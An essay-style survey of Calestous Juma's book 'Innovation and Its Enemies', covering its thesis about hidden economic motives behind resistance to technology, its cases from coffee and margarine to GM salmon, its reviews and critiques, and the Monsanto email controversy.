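# Calestous Juma's "Innovation and Its Enemies": reviews, criticism and influence

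## What the book argues

*Innovation and Its Enemies: Why People Resist New Technologies* (Oxford University Press, 2016) is about public opposition to new technology and what governments and innovators can do to lessen it. Calestous Juma (1953–2017), its author, was a Kenyan scholar of innovation policy. He was the first executive director of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity before he joined the Harvard Kennedy School in 1999 (*The human element*, Harvard Gazette, 2017).

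*Innovation and Its Enemies* was launched on 6 July 2016 in Montreal, at the conference of the International Joseph A. Schumpeter Society. Juma replied to at least one reviewer, the blogger Bates (2016). He died on 15 December 2017, aged 64, before the paperback came out in March 2019.

### The thesis

People usually argue about a new technology in terms of morals, health or the environment. Juma argues that unacknowledged social and economic concerns often lie behind these objections, such as the loss of jobs, income, power or a way of life.

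Juma did not think people were feigning their concerns about innovation. He calls the concerns "genuine" in the introduction, in a passage quoted by both Bates and Cochrane, in *Enemies of Innovation*. The Belfer Center, the part of the Kennedy School where Juma ran a project on science, technology and globalization, calls them "legitimate" on its page for the book. He held that disputes often have a hidden economic layer, but not that all of them do.

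Juma also argued that resistance is strongest where people expect the benefits to go to a small group while the risks fall on everyone. In *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), an article for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that this is why the public so often opposes technologies that large corporations promote. Resistance also grows when the risks look near and the benefits distant, so telling sceptics that later generations will benefit does not help. It follows that very unequal societies should have more bitter technological controversies than others.

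The idea of loss connects these claims. In an interview with Spooner, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, Juma said that opponents "resist loss" and denied that they object to novelty itself or act out of ignorance. But he also said that perceptions, not actual evidence, drive resistance, which is slightly at odds with the word "genuine".

Juma (2016) comes closest to reconciling the two in *Why Perceived Inequality Leads People to Resist Innovation*, an essay on brain implants. He wrote that someone might really hack an implant or control it remotely, but that such security worries provide "a convenient cover" for leaving questions of equity unaddressed. A fear can therefore be well founded and still keep another subject out of the discussion. He told the World Academy of Sciences, in TWAS's *Innovation and Its Enemies*, that asbestos and cigarettes were innovations that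 ended tragically, but he complained that people then judge every later technology by those examples, even where the evidence of safety is good. His thesis by itself gives no way of telling which fears are well founded.

### The nine cases

Juma's evidence is a set of nine histories spread over about 600 years:

1. coffee
2. the printing of the Qur'an
3. margarine
4. farm mechanization
5. electricity
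6. mechanical refrigeration
7. recorded sound
8. transgenic crops, meaning crops that carry genes transferred from another organism by genetic engineering
9. AquAdvantage salmon, a genetically engineered fish

The first seven disputes are long over, while the last two were still running when he wrote.

In most of the nine cases, the opposition includes an incumbent: a firm, trade or institution whose position rests on the existing technology. The incumbent can also be a government. Ottoman rulers forbade the printing of the Qur'an for nearly 400 years. Juma concluded, in an essay that Khaosod English reprinted as *Innovation and Its Discontents* (2016), that the jobs of scribes and calligraphers had not been the main consideration. The rulers' authority depended on controlling religious knowledge, and they had seen printing weaken the pope's authority during the Reformation. When they allowed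 the printing of non-religious texts in 1727, the calligraphers put their inkstands and pencils in coffins and marched to the seat of government in protest, but the rulers went ahead anyway.

The American horse trade had much less power. The trade knew that engineers would improve the tractor faster than breeders could improve the horse, so it advertised. The Horse Association of America issued leaflets that called the mule "the only fool-proof tractor ever built" and pointed out that horses, unlike tractors, could reproduce.

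The coffee case shows how hard it is to establish hidden motives centuries later. In 1675 Charles II of England ordered the suppression of coffeehouses, a year after a women's petition had alleged that coffee made people sterile. In the same essay Juma says that the king probably wanted to protect the market for alcoholic drinks and tea. The blog Minor Thoughts, passing on another writer's retelling of the book's stories, says the king acted because customers sat around for half the day speaking ill of their rulers. One motive is commercial and the other political, but both fit the thesis and neither is related to sterility.

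### Where resistance comes from

The Belfer Center's launch release, *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016), sorts objections to innovation into four categories. A single controversy can involve several of them.

*Intuition* covers quick reactions, often of disgust, that have deep evolutionary roots. New foods easily trigger these reactions, and opponents of refrigeration exploited this with the phrase "embalmed foods".

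*Vested interests* are stakes in the existing order that give their holders a reason to oppose change. The example in the release is the Luddites, early nineteenth-century English textile workers remembered as machine breakers. Juma saw their fight as a clash between economic world views and moral values, so vested interests include more than financial stakes.

*Intellectual arguments* include philosophical objections to manipulating nature, or to robots in manufacturing on the ground that they dehumanize work.

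*Psychological factors* are the vaguest of the four. The release mentions only business models that try to change how people make choices about food and health. Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, gives more detail in his review for the Technology Liberation Front, *Book review Calestous Juma's Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He reports that Juma relies on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, and on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

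Juma based this framework partly on creative destruction, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new products and methods displace old ones. If progress works by displacement, it routinely produces losers, and some of them will fight. Schumpeter wrote in 1912 that innovators risk "social ostracism" and even "direct attack", a remark Juma quoted when he described the Montreal launch.

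Juma also drew on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who later reviewed the book. Bates notes that Juma acknowledged "early inspiration" from an article by Mokyr on innovation and its enemies. Two of the four categories, vested interests and intellectuals opposed on principle, appear in Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History*. Mokyr's conference paper *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) shares the book's main title and describes the mechanism more exactly than Juma's histories do.

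Mokyr asks how a society turns many people's preferences about a new technique into a single decision to adopt it or not. He writes the decision rule as

$$G = \alpha G_M + \beta G_D + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,G_V$$

$G_M$ is the verdict of the market, where people in effect vote with their money. $G_D$ is the verdict of a smaller body with the power to decide, such as a parliament, a court, a panel of experts, a dictator or a violent mob. $G_V$ is the result of a ballot with one vote per person. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be read as the shares of cases decided by the market and by the smaller body.

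When the winners from a technique gain more than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They rarely do, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses, and because compensation invites abuse. The losers therefore have a reason to push $\alpha$ down, taking the decision away from the market, and then to lobby whoever decides instead. Economists use the term *rent seeking* for using law or politics to gain income or protection without producing more. Mokyr stretches the term to cover avoiding losses.

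In Mokyr's account, people can resist innovation without being irrational. He deliberately leaves out differences in taste to show that resistance can arise without them, and he allows that resistance is sometimes a socially useful source of stability. Juma brings intuition and psychology back in, which makes his account more realistic but also harder to test, since almost any objection will fit under one of four headings.

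### Margarine, step by step

In a line Cochrane quotes, Juma called margarine one of the best examples of incumbent industries using legislation against a new technology.

Margarine came from France in 1869 and offered American households a cheaper substitute for butter. This directly threatened the dairy industry, which first responded by frightening customers with claims that margarine caused sterility, stunted growth and male baldness. Opponents called it "bull butter" and said it contained dead horses and mad dogs.

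The federal government then introduced new taxes and rules on labelling, artificial colouring and movement between states. One supporter, a Wisconsin congressman, declared in 1886 that he meant to destroy the manufacture of margarine "by taxing it out of existence". States also passed their own laws, and by the early 1940s, according to Minor Thoughts, two thirds of them banned yellow margarine. Thierer, citing Juma's chapter, adds that five states at one point required any imitation butter to be dyed pink, and that others required ominous black packaging.

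The colour rules are good evidence that the dairy industry wanted to suppress competition, not just prevent fraud. A label or a ban on yellow dye can stop a grocer from passing margarine off as butter, but requiring pink dye goes much further by making the product repulsive. In Mokyr's terms, the dairy industry was losing under $G_M$, where buyers decide through the market, so it took the dispute to legislatures, where it had political allies.

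Dupre (1999) reads the episode as Juma does, using interest-group theory to explain why the US rules on margarine were so severe. She describes margarine as the first domestic food that the US federal government regulated. Canada's rules were even stricter, and Quebec still banned yellow margarine when she wrote.

The dispute over margarine finally reached Iowa State College in April 1943, when economists there published "Putting Dairying on a War Footing", a pamphlet on how to get more dairy products to soldiers during a shortage. Among other things, it proposed that American households eat more margarine and less butter. Iowa was the country's second-largest dairy-producing state, and industry leaders pressed the college president to retract the pamphlet. He gave in, and more than half of the faculty in the Department of Economics and Sociology eventually resigned in protest, as Seim (2008)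 recounts in *The Butter-Margarine Controversy and "Two Cultures" at Iowa State College*.

A review of Juma's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes a pamphlet on margarine's safety to the future Nobel laureate Theodore Schultz and colleagues, but Seim, who worked from the college's archives, names the author as O. H. Brownlee, a doctoral student. Schultz headed the department and led the series in which the pamphlet appeared. Even in this dispute, some of the stated concerns were sincere, as Seim found that some participants cared mainly about whether margarine matched butter in taste and nutrition.

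### The remedies

Juma thought governments should stay involved in innovation. He regarded managing the tension between change and continuity as "one of the most critical functions of government". When the US Food and Drug Administration chose not to regulate fitness trackers, he warned that the public might think the agency was abdicating its duty.

Juma wanted regulation to work differently. He distinguished hazards from risks. Roughly, a hazard is something that can do harm, and the risk is how likely and how serious that harm is in practice. He preferred flexible standards, which regulators could revise as evidence about a product came in, to rigid laws. He also thought regulators too often looked only at the dangers of the new product, when they should compare its risks and benefits with those of whatever it would replace. Regulation could also help a new technology. He found that new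 standards for refrigeration prompted many of the advances that made the machines safe for consumers.

Juma gave political leaders the job of making such decisions, which they often have to do before the evidence is complete. He wanted them to be "decisive" and willing to keep learning, with advice from scientific academies and from advisory offices inside the executive. Thierer, who admired the book, found this part vague, and it is, because Juma describes the qualities of good decision-makers more fully than the decisions they should make.

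Juma argued that many public education programmes wrongly assume that concerns come mainly from ignorance, when well-informed people often share them, and that these programmes alienate their audience. He told Spooner that presenting scientific evidence can intensify resistance if it does not address the underlying loss. He thought that rebutting critics mattered less than getting real products with visible benefits into people's hands.

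The remedy Juma cared about most was *inclusive innovation*, his term for introducing a technology so that poorer people and those likely to lose from it share in its benefits. The Harvard Gazette traces his interest in the idea to a cook stove he helped design. The stove cut harmful indoor smoke, but its users objected because the smoke had kept mosquitoes away.

In the book the idea takes several practical forms:

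- public institutions train people in the new field
- firms set up joint ventures
- owners of intellectual property manage their rights equitably
- companies split the market, so that the new technology goes first into products that do not compete with existing ones
- governments adjust policy to support long-term technology partnerships

These resemble the financial compensation that Mokyr thought so difficult to arrange, but they give the losers a place in the new industry instead of money.

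Bates doubted that such policies could do much, since some people lose from innovation however it arrives. Juma replied with two examples. Mobile phones spread among poor people in Africa because companies sold cheap handsets and prepaid airtime. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, firms such as DuPont that stood to lose their products joined the research into replacements, and a later amendment promoted sharing the new technologies with developing countries. The old technology was still replaced in both cases. Juma also conceded that there were many areas in which inclusive innovation "is not a viable option". Some Americans, for example, had tried to keep a niche for horses in farming alongside the tractor, but the proposal came too late and the tractor was better.

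## What reviewers said, and the honours that followed

Most reviewers enjoyed Juma's histories but wanted more from his analysis. Art Carden, an economist at Samford University, reviewed the book in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (Summer 2017). He called it good nightstand reading, which he thought was true of few academic books, but found the punning chapter titles sometimes "a bit much". Wasiu Popoola, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed it for *Physics World* in "Of old habits and new ideas" (2017). He admired the coffee chapter but regretted that some of the others had less detail.

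Popoola also retold the electricity chapter's story, which fits Juma's thesis unusually well. Thomas Edison had invested in direct current, while his rival George Westinghouse championed alternating current. Edison's side electrocuted animals with alternating current to persuade the public that it was cruel and unsafe. Edison knew that alternating current was the better system, and he mainly wanted to delay it until he could get his money out of direct current.

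### The choice of cases

Popoola's main complaint was that Juma never explains why he picked these nine innovations. Popoola found the book too focused on the United States, apart from the coffee and printing examples. He also regretted the omission of the birth-control pill, which is still controversial in many countries, and suspected that Juma had left it out on purpose.

The pill would have been a harder test of the thesis than margarine, because much of the opposition to it is religious and no obvious industry stands to lose its market. Polio vaccination, with which Popoola opens his review, poses the same problem. Polio cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, yet people in some places still resist the vaccine, and it displaces no trade comparable to dairy farming. If social and economic concerns lie behind these disputes too, they must differ in kind from the dairy farmers' concerns.

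Cochrane thought Juma gave several sides of the debate in the chapters on genetic engineering but said little about whether people can choose to avoid the technology. Many opponents of genetically modified food want it labelled so that they can avoid buying it. Some want a complete ban, because nobody can entirely stop the crops from spreading. Cochrane thought Juma had missed a good comparison with mobile phones, because people can decline to buy one but can hardly avoid the radiation from everyone else's.

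Juma does discuss labels elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Bates quotes. He warns that an apparently legitimate appeal to the "right to know" may be an attempt to brand a product so that consumers reject it. This may be true of some campaigners, but their motives don't determine whether a shopper should be able to tell the two kinds of food apart.

Reviewers disagreed about how well Juma draws his lessons together. He ends each chapter with advice for policymakers, which Carden thought would be of great value to them. A reviewer on the blog Meadow Party (2019) found the advice too scattered and wanted a stronger concluding chapter. The reviewer thought policymakers could find everything they needed in the book but would have to piece it together themselves.

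### Who the enemies are

Carden, writing in a libertarian magazine, thought it was clear why incumbents resist innovations that can make their equipment and skills worth less. He was more puzzled by why people who gain from a technology also oppose it, and why onlookers sympathize with those who want to preserve their way of life at others' expense. He wanted Juma to work out the political theory behind such claims, and he advised enthusiasts for innovation to take incumbents' objections more seriously.

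Carden admitted to playing "citation bingo", in which a reviewer lists the thinkers an author should have used. His list included Ronald Coase, Elinor Ostrom and Friedrich Hayek, and he thought Hayek's work on how knowledge is dispersed through society was relevant to regulators. He also listed Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Olson's theory suggests why dairy farmers had more influence on legislatures than margarine buyers did. But Carden also wanted to know why some people who benefit from a technology join the opposition, and the theory only explains why they stay quiet. He found part of an answer in Juma's remarks on communication. Frightening "what-if" scenarios have great emotional force, so how people present a technology affects whether others accept it.

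In *Change's Challengers* (2017), his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Alex Trembath argued that people in modern economies have more technology than ever, but most live far from where it is made. He thought this distance made public scepticism "inevitable, and appropriate", and that sceptics had a stronger case when nobody had consulted them. Trembath criticized advocates who dismiss such doubts, including supporters of nuclear power who recite safety statistics and climate campaigners who brush aside fuel prices and local preferences. He accepted that listening to sceptics might delay some innovations.

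Trembath concluded that innovation's enemies are "modernity itself", with all its contradictory desires. He had called the book "fittingly titled" near the start of his review, but his conclusion undercuts the title because it leaves no separate group of enemies. It also obscures a distinction that Carden's question depends on. A dairy lobbyist protecting a market and a shopper worried about an unfamiliar food are both part of modernity, but a government has reason to treat them differently.

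The harshest criticism comes from an unsigned customer review reposted by the online shop Desertcart. The reviewer complained that Juma's title gives innovation only "enemies" and no critics, and suspected that the histories served mainly to promote agricultural biotechnology. The reviewer noted that Juma devotes two chapters to the subject and draws parallels with it at the end of the chapters on coffee, printing, margarine and refrigeration. The reviewer did think Juma sincere, and more balanced than another author who favours genetically modified crops. An anonymous opinion carries little weight, but anyone with the book can check which chapters discuss biotechnology. An interest in biotechnology would also help explain Juma's choice of cases, which puzzled Popoola, since most of the nine concern food or farming.

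Other reviewers took nearly opposite messages from the book. The British science writer Matt Ridley, in a piece for The Times that Minor Thoughts excerpts at length, called it "fascinating" and used it to argue against opponents of new technology. He added the example of British canal owners who fought the railways, and concluded that incumbent industries "will do their utmost to stop new challengers". He also compared the bans on yellow margarine with current bans on vaping in countries such as Brazil. That comparison assumes that the health worries about vaping are as baseless as those about margarine, but the history of margarine can't show whether they are.

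The Foreign Affairs reviewer, by contrast, welcomed the book as a corrective to enthusiasm for innovation. The reviewer said it "enriches an often one-sided debate" in which people treat innovation as something to accept "no matter what", a line the publisher quotes in its blurb for the 2019 paperback. Both readings have a basis in Juma's argument, because he held that public concerns are genuine and also that incumbents exploit them.

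### The exchange with Bates

Juma joined the discussion on the economist Winton Bates's blog in October 2016. Bates had enjoyed the book's stories, which made him wonder whether later generations would be amused by his own worries about artificial intelligence and brain implants. But he thought Juma had left out the larger history of attitudes to innovation. Mokyr had described an "industrial enlightenment" that began in western Europe about 300 years ago, and Bates was surprised that Juma neglected it, since he acknowledged Mokyr's influence. Bates wrote that the losers from innovation have not been particularly successful in protecting themselves since that change.

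Juma replied that his cases did address the question, because they showed that public responses had stayed much the same for 600 years. He argued that only the supply of technologies had changed, because science and engineering had grown exponentially. "We have not found a way to reprogram the amygdala", he wrote, meaning a part of the brain involved in fear.

This part of the reply doesn't succeed. Bates asked about the attitudes of societies, and Juma answered with the psychology of individuals. Even if people's first reaction to something new is the same as it was in 1500, what happens next depends on rulers, courts and legislatures. The amygdala can't explain why the Ottoman Empire resisted printing for centuries while Africans took up mobile phones quickly. Juma's own claim that unequal societies have more bitter controversies also implies that responses vary. And since he chose each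 history because it contained a fight, his cases can't show whether such fights have become rarer.

Bates also distrusted the role Juma gave to government. He found it odd that someone so aware of regulators' failings wanted governments to manage innovation with citizen participation. Bates predicted that the participants would in practice be industry, union, consumer and environmental groups, which would look after their own interests at everyone else's expense. He preferred public inquiries by an independent body that would scrutinize each group's claims, and suggested Australia's Productivity Commission as a model.

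Juma's published reply does not address this objection, although the dairy industry's success in the legislatures gives the objection considerable force. A government with more responsibility for managing innovation would give the next threatened industry more chances to succeed in the same way, unless its institutions were better at resisting pressure.

The two men engaged most directly over inclusive innovation. Bates suspected that special policies for inclusion might amount to "smoke and mirrors". He drew on the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey's idea of a "bourgeois deal", in which society lets innovations displace old ways of doing things in exchange for widespread improvements in living standards. On this view, people keep accepting innovation as long as they expect living standards to keep rising.

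Juma took the question to be whether inclusive innovation is compatible with creative destruction. He answered that it is, because much of the disruption comes from the business model rather than the technology itself. His examples of mobile phones in Africa and the Montreal Protocol show that an innovation can be both disruptive and inclusive.

The phones are a weak answer to Bates, however. They included poor customers, but Bates was asking about the people whom an innovation harms, and Juma doesn't identify any in this case. The Montreal Protocol fits better, since DuPont did stand to lose from the new chemicals. But DuPont was in a much better position than a calligrapher or a mule breeder, because it was a large company with the means to develop replacements, and governments had agreed to phase out the old products anyway.

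Juma also gave two smaller examples. He described café au lait as a compromise that produced a new drink and noted that butter and margarine have long coexisted, though he admitted that their coexistence did not come from any strategy of inclusion.

Juma weakens his case most by conceding that inclusion could not save the farm horse. When a new technology is far better, as the tractor was, people with the old skills lose the most and have the strongest reason to fight it. If inclusion often fails in such cases, it fails where Juma's theory predicts the fiercest resistance. Juma showed in his reply that inclusion is sometimes possible, but he did not resolve Bates's doubt about whether it could do much.

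### Scholarly reviews, endorsements and an award

Academic journals also reviewed the book. Mokyr, who had written about the same problem two decades earlier, reviewed it in the Journal of Economic History in 2017. The publisher quotes him as calling it "timely and insightful" and credits the words to the economic history website EH.Net, but the quotation doesn't show what he thought of Juma's use of his ideas. The journal Law, Innovation and Technology ran a four-page *Review of the book Innovation and its enemies* (2018) in March 2018. Mariska Thalitha Bosschaert, of the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology in the Netherlands, published another review that September.

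The publicity for the book relied more on endorsements. The Belfer Center prints fifteen of them, separately from its list of press coverage. The endorsers include the geneticist Craig Venter, the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, the agricultural scientist M. S. Swaminathan and Narayana Murthy, who founded the software company Infosys. Leonel Fernández, a former president of the Dominican Republic, wrote that the book helped him understand the resistance he had met when building the Santo Domingo metro. Adam Thierer, who also reviewed the book very favourably for the Technology Liberation Front, called it the best book on technology policy of the past decade.

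These tributes are good evidence of Juma's standing but much weaker evidence about his argument. Publishers use endorsements to sell books, and many of these endorsers had spent their careers developing or promoting new technology. They also drew different lessons from him. Roberts learned that innovators should engage with the public early, which would give the public a part in the process. Ian Blatchford, the director of the Science Museum Group in Britain, stressed how the average citizen can confuse hazard and risk, treating public concern largely as a misunderstanding. The paperback's publicity lists the endorsements together with extracts from reviews, which makes the critical reception look warmer than it was.

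Juma received one major honour soon after the book came out. The Breakthrough Institute's *Calestous Juma Receives 2017 Breakthrough Paradigm Award* announced a prize for his "scholarship and thought leadership in biotechnology and innovation". WCFIA (2016), Harvard's centre for international affairs, reported the award on 31 October 2016. The institute's statement discusses *The New Harvest*, his 2011 book on African agriculture, before *Innovation and Its Enemies*, so the award was for his work as a whole. The newer book does not appear to have won or been shortlisted for any prize of its own.

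Trembath was the Breakthrough Institute's communications director and the press contact named in its announcement of Juma's award. His review came out a few months later, and the institute mentioned the award when promoting it as a "Breakthrough Review", so the prize and the review are not independent judgements. Still, Trembath defended the public's right to be sceptical, whereas the institute's announcement had referred to overcoming "democratic hurdles to progress".

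The Belfer Center says the press covered the book "extensively around the globe" and lists thirteen outlets, from the Washington Post to BBC Brasil. In February 2019, a month before the paperback came out, Meadow Party's reviewer still called it "so little-known" and thought Juma's death might be the reason.

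## Does the book underrate real risks and overrate vested interests?

Two objections to Juma's argument are easy to confuse. One is that he pays too little attention to opponents who were right about a danger. The other is that he attributes too much of the opposition to what opponents stood to lose. A writer could make either mistake without the other, for example by treating all fears as sincere but assuming they were all wrong.

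Few critics have argued in print that the book underrates real risks or overrates vested interests. The anonymous Desertcart reviewer comes closest to the first objection, complaining that for Juma innovations are "always a good thing". Carden comes closest to the second when he asks about opponents who have nothing to lose. No scholar in science and technology studies, or in the related field of responsible innovation, seems to have argued at length against the book on either ground.

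Sheila Jasanoff, who also taught at the Kennedy School, thinks risk assessment too often lets technical people judge their own work, according to Times Higher Education's review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*. She was not replying to Juma, but her point bears on his remedies. He wanted regulators to follow the evidence, which leaves open who produces it.

### Choosing cases that ended well

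The more serious version of the safety objection, which nobody seems to have published, concerns Juma's choice of cases. In all seven of his historical disputes, the technology was accepted and is now ordinary. His list does not include asbestos, leaded petrol or thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. This is *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases by how they ended, and it hides how often such disputes end differently.

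The choice of cases can hide serious harm. Suppose people have resisted 100 technologies, and 20 of them proved seriously harmful. An author who picks nine cases from the other 80 will find no serious harm, and would find none even if the harmful group were much larger.

Choosing at random would help less than one might expect. Each choice has an 80% chance of landing on a harmless technology, so the chance that all nine are harmless is

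$$0.8^9 \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. (It is nearer 12% if the author never picks the same technology twice.) Nine is a small number. Even if 28% of resisted technologies were harmful, nine random cases would all be harmless about one time in 20.

A history of resistance also leaves out harmful technologies that people accepted too easily. Grist's article about the book, *How do we get off fossil fuels when we've always feared change*, reports that Juma acknowledged such mistakes, including the overuse of DDT and similar pollutants between the 1940s and the 1970s. Most readers take the opposite lesson from the margarine case, that people resist new technologies too much.

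Juma has a reasonable defence. His first page says that the book "identifies the dynamics of social opposition to innovation" (quoted in Anasua Mukherjee Das's 2016 review for the Journal of Scientometric Research). Readers can learn a lot about those dynamics from the margarine case, even if it is a poor guide to how often opponents are right. Juma also included at least one technology that met little resistance. As Cochrane notes, he opens by contrasting transgenic crops with mobile phones, which people adopted everywhere despite possible health risks. And when an interviewer for Thought Economics' *Why we embrace and resist innovation* asked why societies should embrace innovation, he rejected the assumption that they always should.

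This defence works for the histories but not so well for the advice. Juma wrote that the risks of doing nothing "may outweigh the risks of innovating", and TWAS presented the book as a source of strategies to "outmanoeuvre" the forces that stall new technologies. The word "may" is fair, but anyone acting on the advice needs to know how often the risks of doing nothing are greater, and they can't learn that from nine successes. Grist goes further and concludes that people overestimate the risks of change and underestimate the risks of standing still. Supporting a claim about a general tendency requires counting the failures too. In the invented example, a government that overcame all resistance would let in 20 harmful technologies along with the 80 good ones. This might still be worth it, depending on the size of the harms and gains.

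Juma recommends "collective learning" as a response to scepticism. The Desertcart reviewer had hoped this meant that a technology's promoters would learn too, but found that it meant swaying a silent majority, as if promoters had nothing left to learn about their own inventions. This criticism is a little harsh, because in *Why important innovations stall* Juma says people are more likely to accept a technology's risks if they have helped decide on its use, which gives the public a real role. Still, he recommends participation as a way to gain acceptance, and opponents can also be useful because some of them have noticed a fault in the technology.

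### Real dangers in the electricity and refrigeration cases

In two of Juma's cases, the public's fears had some basis. In the electricity case, Grist recounts that a lineman became tangled in overhead wires in New York in 1889, and a crowd watched his body smoke for most of an hour. Towns had rushed to electrify without any standards and ended up with shoddy work, according to the history magazine Distillations. Popoola's retelling of Juma's electricity chapter describes Edison's campaign against alternating current but omits the accidents.

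Edison was self-interested but partly right, because alternating current did have safety disadvantages at the time. According to an interview republished by Pocket, New York City soon required companies to put alternating-current lines underground, which dealt with one danger while keeping the technology. The public could also see that gas lighting, which electricity would replace, caused fires. Juma wanted regulators to make a similar comparison between the risks of a new technology and those of the one it replaces.

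Refrigeration is similar. The natural ice trade told people that refrigerators were expensive, dangerous and unnatural. It was wrong about the food, but the machinery could be dangerous, and large American plants that use ammonia as a refrigerant still come under special safety rules. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lessons Learned from 30 years of Process Safety Management* lists some of what operators must document: how much of the chemical they intend to hold, the safe limits of pressure and temperature, and what would happen outside those limits. Juma credited standards with making refrigerators safe, which implies that they had not been safe enough before.

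Juma's nine historical cases involved some harm, but engineers and regulators could reduce it to a level people would live with. None of the cases is a technology like asbestos, where the sensible response was to stop using it. A reader who knew only these cases might conclude that every real danger has a technical fix.

### An interested party can be right

The charge that Juma's book reduces everything to vested interests is weak, though some of his friendlier readers make him sound cruder than he was. Das, for example, writes that the opponents were mostly industry associations and lobbyists, many of whom gave up once the new product had won consumers' confidence. But the abstract reproduced by WCFIA also mentions threats to cultural identity, and traces modern controversies to distrust of public and private institutions. Juma told Thought Economics that it was not easy to reduce tensions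 over new technologies to a single factor. In his article for the World Economic Forum, he also proposed that people reject technologies that seem to replace their humanity and welcome those that add to it.

The tractor shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Grist notes that in the early 1900s a quarter of American cropland fed draft animals, which kept veterinarians, harness makers and blacksmiths in work. A blacksmith who disliked tractors was protecting his income, his skill and his place in his town, and he might not have been able to say which mattered most.

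A more serious worry is that readers will dismiss an opponent's claim because of the opponent's motive. Incumbents gain from a safety scare whether or not the danger is real, so their warnings are weak evidence of danger, but their motive is not evidence that the technology is safe.

If incumbents raise an alarm about all 100 of the invented technologies, each alarm has a 20% chance of being right, the same chance one would have guessed without it. If they instead raise an alarm about 90% of the harmful technologies and 60% of the harmless ones, there are 18 true alarms and 48 false ones, and the chance that a given alarm is right rises to 27%. That chance falls below 20% only if incumbents raise the alarm more often about harmless technologies than about harmful ones. This could happen, because an industry has most to fear from a product that is plainly better than its own. But someone would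 have to show that it does happen, and the discovery that dairy farmers paid for a scare doesn't show this.

Juma did not make this mistake outright, since he called the public's concerns genuine, but his book makes it easy for readers to do so. His examples of interested opponents are vivid, and most of those opponents' health claims were absurd. He gives far less attention to the people selling new products, who also gain from what the public believes about safety. Trembath at least allowed that opposition might be necessary when an innovation would profit the few at the expense of the many.

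### What became of the salmon and the crops

Of the two disputes still open in 2016, the one over AquAdvantage salmon has since ended badly for the innovator.

The fish is an Atlantic salmon with genes from other fish that make it grow faster. Researchers at Memorial University in Newfoundland developed it in 1989. In August 2017 its owner, AquaBounty, announced that it had sold about 4.5 tons in Canada. This was the first sale of a genetically engineered animal for food on the open market, and the company had taken more than 25 years to reach it, according to Scientific American's *First Genetically Engineered Salmon Sold in Canada*. On 11 December 2024 AquaBounty said it would close its last farm and cull the remaining fish. Its finance chief said the company had spent over a year trying to raise enough money to keep going, as Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first ever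 GMO fish ceases operations* (2024) reports.

People disagree about why genetically engineered salmon failed. National Fisherman's *The rise and fall of genetically engineered salmon* says there was simply "no demand". National Fisherman is a trade publication for commercial fishing, whose readers have reason to welcome the failure, but it may still be right. Friends of the Earth's *Genetically Engineered Salmon Production Ends as AquaBounty Shutters Last Facility* cites legal and regulatory challenges as well as market rejection.

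These explanations overlap. Environmental groups had fought the US approval in court for years and had won promises from major grocers and food service companies not to stock the fish, according to FERN's *AquaBounty, developer of GMO salmon, to cease fish farming operations*. Because of those promises, low sales don't show what shoppers would have chosen. The salmon's opponents turned to retailers after losing at the regulator, while the dairy industry had gone the other way, from the market to the legislature.

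The salmon's failure fits well with Juma's view that people resist an innovation when they see the benefits going to someone else, since faster growth mainly helps the fish farmer. It fits less well with his advice that real products in the marketplace matter more than rebutting critics, because the salmon did reach the market and still failed. But so many retailers refused it that this was a weak test of his advice.

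The failure does not show that the salmon was dangerous, since a company can go broke selling something safe. The salmon therefore can't replace the missing asbestos case, but it does give Juma's list a technology that met resistance and failed. Das had described all nine chapters as accounts of how technologies overcome social and political barriers, which was premature for the salmon.

Some of the losses fell on people who had welcomed the technology. AquaBounty had begun building a large salmon farm in the village of Pioneer, Ohio, and once expected to have fish ready for market there in 2025. *The One That Got Away* (Clark, 2025), published by the news organization ProPublica, reports that the village granted the farm 15 years of property tax relief and borrowed millions of dollars for an electrical substation. The farm was still unfinished nearly three years after work began, and unused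 tanks, pumps and filters had gone to auction. The local schools never received the money they had expected from the project, and voters twice rejected their requests for more taxes in 2024. Juma had told Spooner that society should share both the benefits and the risks of new technologies, but Pioneer bore the risks without getting the benefits it expected.

The dispute over transgenic crops has not ended so clearly. In 2016 Juma told Spooner that the crops still faced challenges across Africa, partly because people saw them as a risk to existing ways of farming. He attributed much of the opposition to a deep feeling of exclusion, since companies had developed the products without local input.

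Genetically modified food remained contested in Kenya, Juma's own country. Kenya banned imports of it in 2012. The cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought, and opponents challenged the decision in court. Juma's account can explain the timing, because a drought makes the harm of doing nothing easy to see. But a cabinet decision in an emergency is little evidence of whether the public had changed its mind, and the court cases suggest that many objectors had not.

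### The Monsanto emails

The year before Juma's book came out, Krantz (2015) reported in the Boston Globe article *Harvard Professor Failed To Disclose Connection* that the seed company Monsanto had suggested the topic of a paper Juma published in December 2014. The paper, "Global Risks of Rejecting Agricultural Biotechnology", did not mention Monsanto. It appeared on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project, which favours genetically modified crops.

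In August 2013 Eric Sachs, who ran regulatory policy and scientific affairs at Monsanto, emailed Juma and eight other academics to propose seven short papers, each matched to one or two of them. He gave Juma a summary and the headline "Consequences of Rejecting GM crops". He proposed that outside organizations handle production and publicity so that the academics could write without Monsanto's direct involvement. Mother Jones thought Juma's finished paper closely resembled the request. The campaign group US Right to Know first obtained the emails, through a public records request to the University of Florida.

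One version of the Globe's story, reposted in the campaign group GMWatch's *Calestous Juma's Monsanto connection exposed* (2015), says Monsanto "assigned" Juma the topic. Krantz's other version says "suggested", which fits the emails better.

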